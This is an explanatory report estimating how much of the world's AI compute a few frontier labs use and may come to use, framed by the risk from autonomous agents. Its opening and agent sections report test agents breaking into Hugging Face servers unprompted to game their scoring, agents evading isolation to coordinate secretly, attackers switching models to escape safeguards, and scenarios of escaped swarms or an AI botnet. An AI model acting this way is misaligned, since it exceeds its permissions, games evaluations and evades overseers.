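# Concentration of AI compute in a few companies and the scale of risk from autonomous agents

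## What AI compute, agents and botnets are

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, use a large and growing part of the world's AI computing power. Some of it runs *agents*, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own using the tools of an ordinary computer. In July 2026 several hundred agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. In September Anthropic's chief executive warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over the internet with a botnet. These risks raise the question of whether it matters that so few companies hold the machines such agents run on.

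### Compute, in chips and in gigawatts

*AI compute* is the stock of specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, but Google and Amazon also have their own chips, called TPUs and Trainium. Because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one, analysts weight each chip by its speed when they measure compute. The usual unit is the *H100-equivalent* (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip.

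*Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, converts chips into H100 equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them come to 2.3 million H100e. A million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips come to about 660,000.

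These speeds come from specification sheets, and Epoch AI cautions that real performance can differ a lot from them, depending on the software, the memory and the links between chips. To run a model through a long task, a chip has to repeatedly read the model and the record of the task from memory, so memory speed can matter as much as arithmetic speed. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li built an index that accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication, and found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year while the world's 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. If that is right, H100e figures understate how fast the capacity to run agents is growing.

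The other measure is electric power. AI companies seldom disclose which chips they have, but they do talk about how much power their data centres can draw, in gigawatts (GW). OpenAI gave its total as 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, about what 1.5 million American homes use. It isn't always clear whether such a figure covers only the computing equipment ("IT power") or the whole facility with its cooling, which can need 1.1 to 1.7 times as much. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats OpenAI's figure as IT power, with a one-in-ten chance that this is wrong. The chips' own rated power is lower than IT power, at roughly half of what the whole facility draws.

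The bigger complication is that a gigawatt provides more compute every year. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 draws 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and networking. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, draws 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.53 H100s. One gigawatt therefore supports about 690,000 H100e if the chips are H100s and about 1.2 million if they are GB200s.

No company swaps its whole fleet at once, so actual fleets improve more slowly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) sets OpenAI's disclosed power beside estimates of its compute, and dividing one by the other shows the drift:

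| End of year | OpenAI's power | Estimated compute | Compute per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | about 515,000 H100e |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | about 643,000 H100e |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | about 917,000 H100e |

That is a gain of about a third per year, though it partly reflects Epoch AI's method, which derives compute from power and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found nearly the same pace, 1.34 times a year, across the largest AI machines, and attributed almost all of it to more efficient chips. So a tenth of the gigawatts now under construction will probably provide more compute than a tenth of today's gigawatts. Compute per megawatt also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI estimates about 1,009 H100e per megawatt for Google's TPUs and 754 for Trainium2.

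### Owning, using, training, running

Most of these chips belong to the *hyperscalers*, the largest cloud and internet companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, on some lists, Oracle. This group partly overlaps with the *frontier labs*, which build the most capable models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they depend on. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it added CoreWeave and SpaceX. Epoch AI's ownership data counts these chips under the companies that rent them out.

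A company can also own far more compute than its AI lab can use. Google rents out much of its compute, including some to Anthropic, a competitor of Google DeepMind, and uses more of it to run search and advertising. Only the remainder is available to Google DeepMind.

The risk from agents depends more on who uses a chip than on who owns it, because the company that decides what runs on a chip decides whether agents run on it. A lab's *compute share* therefore means the share of the world's AI compute that it uses. Some compute is hard to classify. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models from their own data centres, and the lab may have no operational control over those machines. Epoch AI estimates that counting these machines or leaving them out changes its figures for the two labs by 10 to 25%.

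Labs use their compute mainly for training and inference. *Training* sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and labs run many smaller experiments alongside the big training runs. *Inference* is running the finished model, for customers or for the lab's own staff. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, including training, after research took the larger share in 2024.

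Agents run on inference. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that long, many-step agent work now makes up most commercial inference traffic. But a lab's agents can use more than the inference share of its compute budget, because they also run during training and testing. Much of modern training consists of letting a model attempt tasks as an agent and rewarding the attempts that succeed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking skill, so they were using research compute and serving no customers.

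### Agents and swarms

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads the task and writes a command. The program runs the command on a computer and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next command. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes the kind of system this leads to, which has every interface that a person working remotely has, from mouse and keyboard to open internet access, and can work on a task alone for hours, days or weeks.

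The loop usually runs in two places. The model runs on AI chips (also called accelerators) in a data centre, while the commands run somewhere else, often in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off virtual computer that needs no AI chips. To keep going, an agent needs a model, either a copy of the parameters or access to someone else's copy. It also needs accelerator time, which somebody has to pay for, and credentials, such as the key that identifies a customer to an AI company's servers or the password to a cloud account. Finally, it needs a network connection, both to link the model to the place where the commands run and to reach anything outside. If an agent loses any of these, it stops, or at least stops affecting the outside world.

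Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use a similar list to count agents. Their unit is a model together with its memory, tools and compute, counted only while active. A stolen file of parameters on a disk is not an agent, and neither is a hijacked server with nothing running on it. A controller and the subordinate agents it assigns work to count as one unit if they act as one system. Other people count each subordinate separately, so any total depends on the counting rule. Units drop out of the count when they use up their compute budget, their credentials expire, or someone detects them and shuts them down.

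A *swarm* is a group of agents that share information and coordinate their work, rather than merely running at the same time. If each of a hundred separate agents has a 1% chance of completing a break-in, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Copies of one model are likely to fail in similar ways, so the real chance would be lower. Adding more separate agents doesn't help with a break-in that none of them can complete. In a swarm, one agent can find a password, another can work out what it opens, and a third can use that access to continue, so the group may finish something that no member could have finished alone.

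Agents need only some channel between them to form a swarm, such as a shared file, a controller that collects and redistributes results, or a place to post messages. Developers often provide one. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and OpenAI allows some of its agents to delegate to others and talk with them. A swarm can also form without anyone deciding to build one. OpenAI means its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and testing, but before the attack on Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 of them found a way around that and set up a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the group reached milestones its members probably could not have reached alone.

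### Botnets

A *botnet* is a network of hijacked computers or devices under one controller's command. Botnets are much older than AI agents and ordinarily involve no AI. In March 2026 the US Justice Department, working with German and Canadian police, acted against four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, according to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese technology press article on Amodei's warning. The operators had launched hundreds of thousands of attacks and sold other criminals access to the devices.

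One hijacked camera can do little, but several hundred thousand sending traffic to the same website can exhaust its servers or bandwidth so that real visitors cannot get through. Botnets also send spam and steal data.

Adding devices to a botnet can cost very little. Mirai, a botnet program that spread about ten years ago, scanned the internet for devices and tried a list of factory-set usernames and passwords. The early version had 64 combinations, which were enough to capture a great many cameras and routers whose owners had never changed the defaults. Upkeep costs even less because the owners pay for the electricity and internet connection, so the controller needs little more than a way to send orders.

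Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, says in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) that an ordinary botnet costs little to keep going, while a swarm of agents needs models and compute for as long as it runs. A camera or a home router can relay an agent's traffic, but it cannot run a frontier model.

The phrase "AI botnet" can therefore mean two different things, and Sabin notes that Amodei gave few specifics about which he had in mind. In the first, agents running on a company's chips break into ordinary devices and install ordinary malware. That botnet would need no AI chips once it was in place, and it could outlast the agents that built it. In the second, the agents themselves move onto hijacked machines and run there, so they must either capture AI chips or stay connected to a model running on someone else's. Limits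 on compute constrain the second kind of botnet far more than the first.

### Whose agents

"A single actor's agents" is also ambiguous, and the importance of concentrated compute depends on which of three situations one means.

The company's agents may be acting against its wishes. People usually call such agents *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue aims neither the developer nor the user intended. The Hugging Face incident is the clearest example so far (the agents were looking for clues about how OpenAI would score their test), and Amodei writes that similar, milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Such agents start with everything they need, because the company has already supplied the model, the chips and at least some network access. At first, there are only as many of them as the company launched. The company has strong reason to stop them once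 it notices, and they are running on machines it uses.

The company, or someone inside it, may also be directing the agents deliberately. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei counted AI companies as a tier of risk because they control large data centres and frontier models, a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) picked up. His argument concerns what companies have the means to do and does not describe any actual attack. Compute share translates most directly into scale in this situation, because management could in principle turn most of a fleet over to one purpose and switch off the safeguards that apply to customers. The people who would normally shut the agents down would be the ones giving the orders. A lone employee could command much less of the fleet and would have to hide the activity from colleagues.

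The third possibility is an outsider, meaning anyone without their own frontier lab, such as a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. According to Sabin, Google and Anthropic both reported in September 2026 that such hackers were already using swarms to automate attacks. An outsider can pay for access to a lab's model or steal a paying customer's key, but either way the agents run on chips operated by the lab or its cloud partners, where somebody may be monitoring them. An outsider can instead run an *open-weight* model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on rented or hijacked chips. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has seen attackers switch to such models after running into the safeguards on Anthropic's model, Claude. They lose some skill by switching, but not much. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind closed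 models at hacking in October 2026. An outsider using an open-weight model can run only as many agents as they can find chips for, and a lab's share of compute doesn't directly limit that number.

Agents can also move from one of these situations to another. A swarm that escaped from a lab and kept running on stolen access keys would still be misaligned and under no one's direction, but it would have to get its compute the way criminals do.

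## How much compute the leading AI companies use now

No frontier lab publishes a count of the chips it uses. The best substitutes are the estimates that Epoch AI released in September 2026, which describe the end of 2025:

| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
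| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million H100e | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

"Used" here means available to the lab. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how many of the chips are in use at any moment. OpenAI has the highest median estimate, but its interval overlaps so much with Google DeepMind's that either could have had more compute. Anthropic almost certainly had less than OpenAI.

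### From OpenAI's gigawatts to a number of chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five companies that has disclosed its capacity over several years, most recently 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI first adjusts this figure to account for uncertainty. OpenAI seems to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW, so the true number could be 50 MW higher or lower. Its internal tally may also be slightly off, and there is a small chance that the figure includes cooling. After these adjustments, the median estimate is 1,950 MW, with a range from 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

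Next, Epoch AI works out which chips that power was running. OpenAI mostly rents chips on contracts lasting several years, so they stay in its fleet once they arrive. Epoch AI therefore only has to identify the chips in each year's additions of 0.4 GW in 2024 and 1.3 GW in 2025. OpenAI used Nvidia chips almost exclusively in those years, so Epoch AI assumes that each addition had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales, allowing half a quarter to two quarters for installation.

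Epoch AI estimates a company's mix of chips from each type's share of the total power draw of the chips Nvidia sold, rather than its share of the number sold. In its illustration, Nvidia sells a million H100s that draw 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that draw 1,000 watts each, so H100s account for 60% of the power. If OpenAI added 100 MW that year, 60 MW would go to 40,000 H100s and 40 MW to 40,000 A100s. Each type is then weighted by its speed.

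For 2025, this method adds about 1.36 million H100e for 1.3 GW of new power, or roughly 1,040 H100e per megawatt. That is between the compute per megawatt of the H100 and the GB200, so the total depends a good deal on how quickly Nvidia's newer chips went from the factory to the data centres OpenAI rents. A longer delay means fewer of those chips were installed by December, which lowers the estimate.

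OpenAI's compute can also be estimated from its spending. It reportedly spent $16.3 billion on renting compute in 2025, and dividing its rate of spending at the end of the year by the going price of a chip-hour gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The two methods agree less well for 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000, though their ranges overlap. The 2025 spending estimate also suggests that OpenAI's 1.9 GW does not include cooling. If the 1.9 GW covered whole facilities, OpenAI's compute would be just over 1 million H100e, which is below the entire range that the spending supports.

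### The other four labs

The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most certain because nearly all of its compute was at two campuses near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, whose chip counts SpaceX has largely disclosed. The two campuses held about 554,000 H100e, and smaller sites and rented machines added perhaps 60,000. The main uncertainty is whether another cluster of 110,000 chips had begun to come online before the new year. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher median for the total, 635,000 H100e, but the difference is too small to matter here.

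Epoch AI bases its estimate for Anthropic on a memo from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in how the two companies compared. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that about half the power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than the newest Nvidia chips, and estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e.

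Evidence from individual sites supports a number of that size. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier, and by the end of 2025 the campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips (470,000 H100e). A site in Mississippi with another 200,000 H100e probably served Anthropic too. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

The spending figures match these estimates less well. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but according to the memo it has about 74% as much power. If compute were proportional to spending, Anthropic would have only about 730,000 H100e, which is below Epoch AI's interval. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's, which could explain the gap. I would be surprised if the lower number were right, given how much hardware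 was in Indiana and Mississippi alone.

Outsiders know fairly well how much compute Google and Meta own, but neither company discloses how much goes to its lab, Google DeepMind or Meta Superintelligence Labs. At the end of 2025 Google owned chips worth about 4.98 million H100e, of which Epoch AI assumes 69%, or 3.42 million, were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. That half includes business customers' use of Gemini, which counts as DeepMind's, and the chips Google rents to outsiders such as Anthropic, which don't. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which comes to 46% of the running total, or 1.58 million H100e.

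The 35% and 57% are estimates, not figures from Google. Epoch AI gives ranges of 20–61% and 40–81% for them, and the indirect evidence conflicts. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimates that DeepMind's training and research alone used about 40% of Google's compute. If half of the total does go to the cloud business, consumer use of Gemini would leave little for Google's search and advertising systems.

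The estimate for Meta has the same weak point. Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, with roughly 1.72 million running, and it uses much of that to choose the posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates the share used by Meta's new AI lab at 52%, with a range from 33 to 81%, and adds about 90,000 H100e of rented compute. It bases the 52% on some offhand remarks by analysts on a podcast, a SemiAnalysis model and Meta's public enthusiasm for the lab, and calls the estimate "vibe-sy". Better chip counts would do little to narrow the range, because the missing fact is how Meta divides its compute internally.

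### The five labs' share of the world's compute

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Their share of the world's compute depends on how many chips were running. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but a chip can spend weeks or months in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

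| | If 16 million H100e were running | If 12 million were running |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% | 15% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 18% | 24% |
| All five labs | 38% | 51% |

The 51% is a little too high because the medians assume a delay shorter than two quarters. A two-quarter delay would also mean that fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips were running. If both companies are at the low end of Epoch AI's range for chips in operation, DeepMind has about 1.26 million H100e and Meta's lab has about 0.84 million. The five together then have about 47% of 12 million.

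Errors in the lab estimates matter about as much as the delay. If the five errors are unrelated, the total is probably between 5.2 and 7.5 million H100e, or 33 to 47% of 16 million. A share well above half would require both slow installation worldwide and large allocations inside Google and Meta.

Epoch AI had reached a similar answer in May 2026, before it built the detailed models. It estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's compute. Google and Meta owned about a third, and if each company's lab used half of its chips, that would add about 15%. Epoch AI concluded that the five probably used less than half in total. Both estimates draw on much of the same evidence, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring.

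It is clearer that the five labs' share of the world's AI compute is rising than how large that share is. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024 add up to just under 1.5 million H100e for the five labs, so their compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. That would have raised their share by about two-fifths. The 2024 figures are less certain, though, and Epoch AI describes its DeepMind allocation for that year as "a fairly unprincipled guess".

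Most of the world's AI compute was therefore used for other things at the end of 2025. Recommendation systems at Google and Meta use a large part of it. Some goes to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, image and video generation, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI labs. Epoch AI has not estimated how much compute those labs use, and it could be a large amount.

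### Who owns the chips and who rents them

Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. These estimates cover all chips sold, including those not yet installed, so they aren't exactly comparable with shares of compute in use.

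Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute, less than any of the five American giants, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This figure excludes smuggled chips and anything Chinese companies rent abroad. By one estimate, smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Even several times that number would be small compared with the millions of chips the American companies own.

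The owners and the labs are tied together by rental contracts, and in 2026 the contracts became hard to follow:

| Who uses the chips | Main owners | Other arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google | Added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026; also uses Microsoft |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Google rents from SpaceX from October 2026 |
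| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Meta has deals with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | Has rented from Oracle |

Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. A chip that OpenAI uses through Microsoft may therefore belong to a third company.

SpaceX rents compute to its own lab's competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic later signed a second agreement for more compute, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the two agreements at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything. Google, which rents its own chips to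 Anthropic, agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips starting in October.

Deals like these can change one lab's share without changing the total for the five. When Anthropic took over Colossus 1, its compute grew by about as much as SpaceXAI's shrank.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it depends on competitors for compute, and that they might "prioritize their own compute needs". Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its compute, invest in it, buy its models and sell rival ones, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic is now arranging data centres of its own, but partners will build and manage them and Anthropic will lease the machines. In the first half of 2026 it spent only $482 million on property and equipment, while it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had yet to begin, according to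 Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*.

### Models served through other companies' clouds

When a cloud company sells access to a lab's models, Epoch AI uses the lab's accounting of costs and revenue to decide whether to count the chips as the lab's. Anthropic pays for the compute and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI counts those chips as Anthropic's. OpenAI didn't pay for the machines Microsoft used and booked only 20% of the revenue, so Epoch AI doesn't count them as OpenAI's. Since OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of that revenue.

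Cloud partners use a modest amount of compute to serve the Anthropic models they sell. Anthropic reportedly paid them $360 million in 2025 as their share of sales. If they kept 20 to 40% of each sale, total sales through them were roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from running models. Most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training that year, so the chips behind those sales were only about a tenth of its total. Microsoft's machines running OpenAI models may have equaled up to 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. In May, Epoch AI had allowed for as much as 50%.

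The combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic changes little if the same counting rule is applied to both. Without the partners' chips, the two labs have about 2.8 million H100e, or 18% of a running stock of 16 million. With those chips included, and Microsoft's counted at 25%, they have about 3.4 million, or 21%. The gap between the two labs changes more. OpenAI has about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute under Epoch AI's mixed rule, and about 1.8 times if both totals include the partners' chips.

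The narrower total is more useful for estimating how much compute a lab could turn over to its own agents, since it couldn't count on machines that Microsoft operates. The wider total is more useful for estimating how many copies of a lab's model are running anywhere, since a flaw in the model would be present in every copy.

### What has changed since December 2025

Epoch AI last updated its estimates of the labs' compute, in *Leading AI companies*, on 9 September 2026, so no equally careful figures exist for the end of 2026. The totals have certainly changed since then. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an eighth of the estimated 16 million H100e running worldwide nine months earlier.

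SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in its two campuses by the middle of 2026, which left around 1.1 million for SpaceXAI after Anthropic took over Colossus 1. The Indiana campus grew by about 200,000 H100e in the first half of the year. This growth and Colossus 1 would have brought Anthropic from 1.19 million to nearly 1.7 million H100e, not counting its other new capacity. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

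Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing give the most recent hard numbers, but they are in dollars. Forlini reported that compute cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. That is more than the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent on cloud compute in all of 2025.

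Anthropic's compute probably grew by much less than its bill. About $5.0 billion of its third-quarter costs went on short-term deals, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as saying that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than what it buys on multi-year contracts. As an indication of the difference, Google's deal with SpaceX works out at about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with the $1.30 to $1.60 that Epoch AI took from a survey of long-term prices in August 2025. Over a quarter, $10 billion would rent about 2.3 million H100e at $2 an hour but only about 1 million at $4.50, which is fewer than Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

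## How much of the new capacity they are expected to take

OpenAI and Anthropic used about a fifth of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, but they may take a much larger share of what is built next. The most specific forecast comes from Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, in Dwarkesh's August 2026 podcast interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He expects the two companies to take about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and 40 to 50% of the compute added in 2027. If the trend continues, he expects them to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028.

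He expects the world to add 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and roughly 70 GW in 2028. SemiAnalysis sells research to investors and reserves its detailed models for paying clients, so outsiders can check the forecast mainly by seeing whether its numbers are consistent with each other and with what the companies have disclosed. Epoch AI, a non-profit, has published a rougher projection.

### Why the labs can outbid others

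Patel puts the usual cost of compute at $10 to $15 million per megawatt per year. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt, so it can pay well over the going rate and still make a profit. It can then spend that profit on training a better model, which earns even more per megawatt.

Other buyers can't pay as much for compute. According to Patel, almost anyone can install a rack of Nvidia chips, download the Chinese open-weight model Kimi and sell access to it for more than the compute costs. That business works at $10 to $15 million per megawatt but probably fails at $25 million, a price at which Anthropic would still do well.

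Anthropic's own accounts support this, though they show a smaller margin. Forlini reports revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. That is about $2.10 of revenue for each dollar of compute, while Patel's figures suggest up to $5. Patel says the labs use only about 40% of their compute to serve customers, with research taking up much of the rest. If that share holds for Anthropic, it earns a little over $5 for each dollar of compute used to serve customers, in line with Patel's figure. But a lab has to pay for its research compute too, so the lower ratio is the better guide to how much it can bid.

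This bidding power is new and not very stable. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 160% of its revenue in 2025 and 55% in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, but short-term deals had pushed the compute bill to nearly $10 billion, which raised the share to about 59%.

SpaceX's rentals are the clearest example of the mechanism. SpaceX built its data centres before it had a customer for them, and Patel says it then rented out compute at $25 to $40 million per megawatt. Anthropic paid prices like these, but Google did too, so the two leading labs are not the only companies that can afford them.

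### Do the numbers add up?

Patel says OpenAI started 2026 with 2 GW and Anthropic with less than 2 GW, and that both will end it above 5 GW. They began the year with about 3.3 GW between them (1.9 GW and 1.4 GW), so their share of a 30 GW year depends on how far above 5 GW they get:

| Each company at the end of 2026 | Added by the two together | Share of 30 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 6.7 GW | 22% |
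| 5.5 GW | 7.7 GW | 26% |
| 6 GW | 8.7 GW | 29% |

The 30% is right only if "above 5" means about 6. Elsewhere in the interview Patel says "about a third", which would require nearly 6.7 GW each. Epoch AI cites third-party forecasts of 5 to 6 GW each, which gives the same 22 to 29%. Epoch doesn't name the forecasters, and SemiAnalysis may be one of them, so this is weak confirmation.

Patel's 30 GW looks reasonable. At the GB200's 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt, it is about 36 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100e were running and expects the world's compute to roughly triple in 2026, which would add a similar amount, about 32 million. But if the 30 GW includes cooling and the labs' figures don't, the 22% becomes about 27%.

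About a quarter therefore seems a safer estimate for 2026 than 30%. Since the two companies already had around a fifth of the total, taking a quarter of the additions would raise their overall share by only a few percentage points.

The forecast for 2027 is much bolder. If the two companies together took 40 to 50% of 50 GW, they would add 20 to 25 GW and reach about 16 to 18 GW each. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027, as Epoch AI reported it in May, was a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If both companies went from 6 GW to 12 GW during the year, 12 GW being Epoch AI's example, their combined share of the additions would be only 24%. OpenAI has raised its spending plans by a quarter since then, but that wouldn't make up the difference. Patel bases his figure on contracts the companies have already signed, and he may know of some that are not public.

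His claim about 2028 concerns usable computing power rather than gigawatts. He says the chips now going into data centres do three to five times as much work per watt as the generation before, so whoever takes the new gigawatts gets more than a proportional share of the compute. (On Nvidia's specification sheets the gain from the H100 to the GB200 is only about 1.75 times, though specifications leave out much of what matters for running agents.)

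A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Patel agreed with his host that the world would have over 200 GW by the end of 2028, which implies that about 50 GW was there before 2026. Suppose that each of those older gigawatts counts as a quarter of a new one, and that the two labs take 9 GW in 2026 and 22.5 GW in 2027, as Patel expects. Their position at the end of 2028 then depends on that year's additions:

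| Share of 2028 additions taken by the two labs | Their share of usable compute at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41% |
| 60% | 46% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 80% | 54% |

If chips also keep improving by a third each year, the two labs would reach half by taking about 62% of the 2028 additions. Either way, they need another big jump after 2027 to hold a majority. Patel had doubts about that jump. When his host suggested that the labs might have 100 GW between them by then, he replied that it "may be a little difficult", because they would have to buy 70 to 80% of that year's new compute. By his own figures, they would have to buy about 90%.

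Epoch AI's projection starts from growth rates instead. Suppose the top two labs have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

*share after n years = 20% × (4/3)ⁿ*

This gives 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. The share doubles in about two and a half years. Epoch AI calls this a "naïve illustration" and doesn't offer it as a forecast. If the first year begins at the end of 2025, the labs would have a little under half by the end of 2028, or 36% if they start from 15%, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the two.

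Both methods therefore put the labs' share at somewhere between a third and a half by the end of 2028, which is closer agreement than the headlines suggest. The labs could reach a clear majority by then, but only if they beat both OpenAI's earlier plan and the growth rates of 2025. Their growth also has to slow at some point, because a company that already uses most of the world's compute can't grow much faster than the world's compute does. Epoch AI estimates that quadrupling every year from there would require the industry to more than double its capital spending annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

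### What the two companies have signed

The *capacity pipeline* is the data centre capacity that companies have contracted, planned or begun to build but not yet switched on. OpenAI's pipeline is easier to express in gigawatts, and Anthropic's in dollars.

The most often quoted figure for OpenAI's spending on compute is $750 billion by 2030, up from about $600 billion. *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, a Chinese financial news article by 鲍 and 张, traces the figure to a *Wall Street Journal* story of 22 July 2026. It is a projection, and only part of it is under contract. The article also lists OpenAI's cloud deals. In addition to these deals, there are two large campuses, one in Ohio and one in Georgia. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) describes the Georgia campus.

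| OpenAI deal or site | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 6 GW | mostly still in development |
| Amazon | $138 billion, including 2 GW of Trainium chips | over eight years |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | not disclosed |
| Pike County, Ohio | up to about 8 GW | first 0.8 GW expected by 2028 |
| Georgia | 3.2 GW | planned |

Excluding Microsoft, these total about 19 GW, ten times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Collins's $30 billion figure for Georgia can't include the chips, because servers and networking usually cost $40 to $50 billion per gigawatt, according to Patel. At that rate, equipping 3.2 GW would cost at least $128 billion more.

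The press has reported five or six different totals for Anthropic's commitments within ten weeks. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* was the source of one, which newsletters and other news sites repeated in September. Most of the others come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it filed on 26 October and has since amended.

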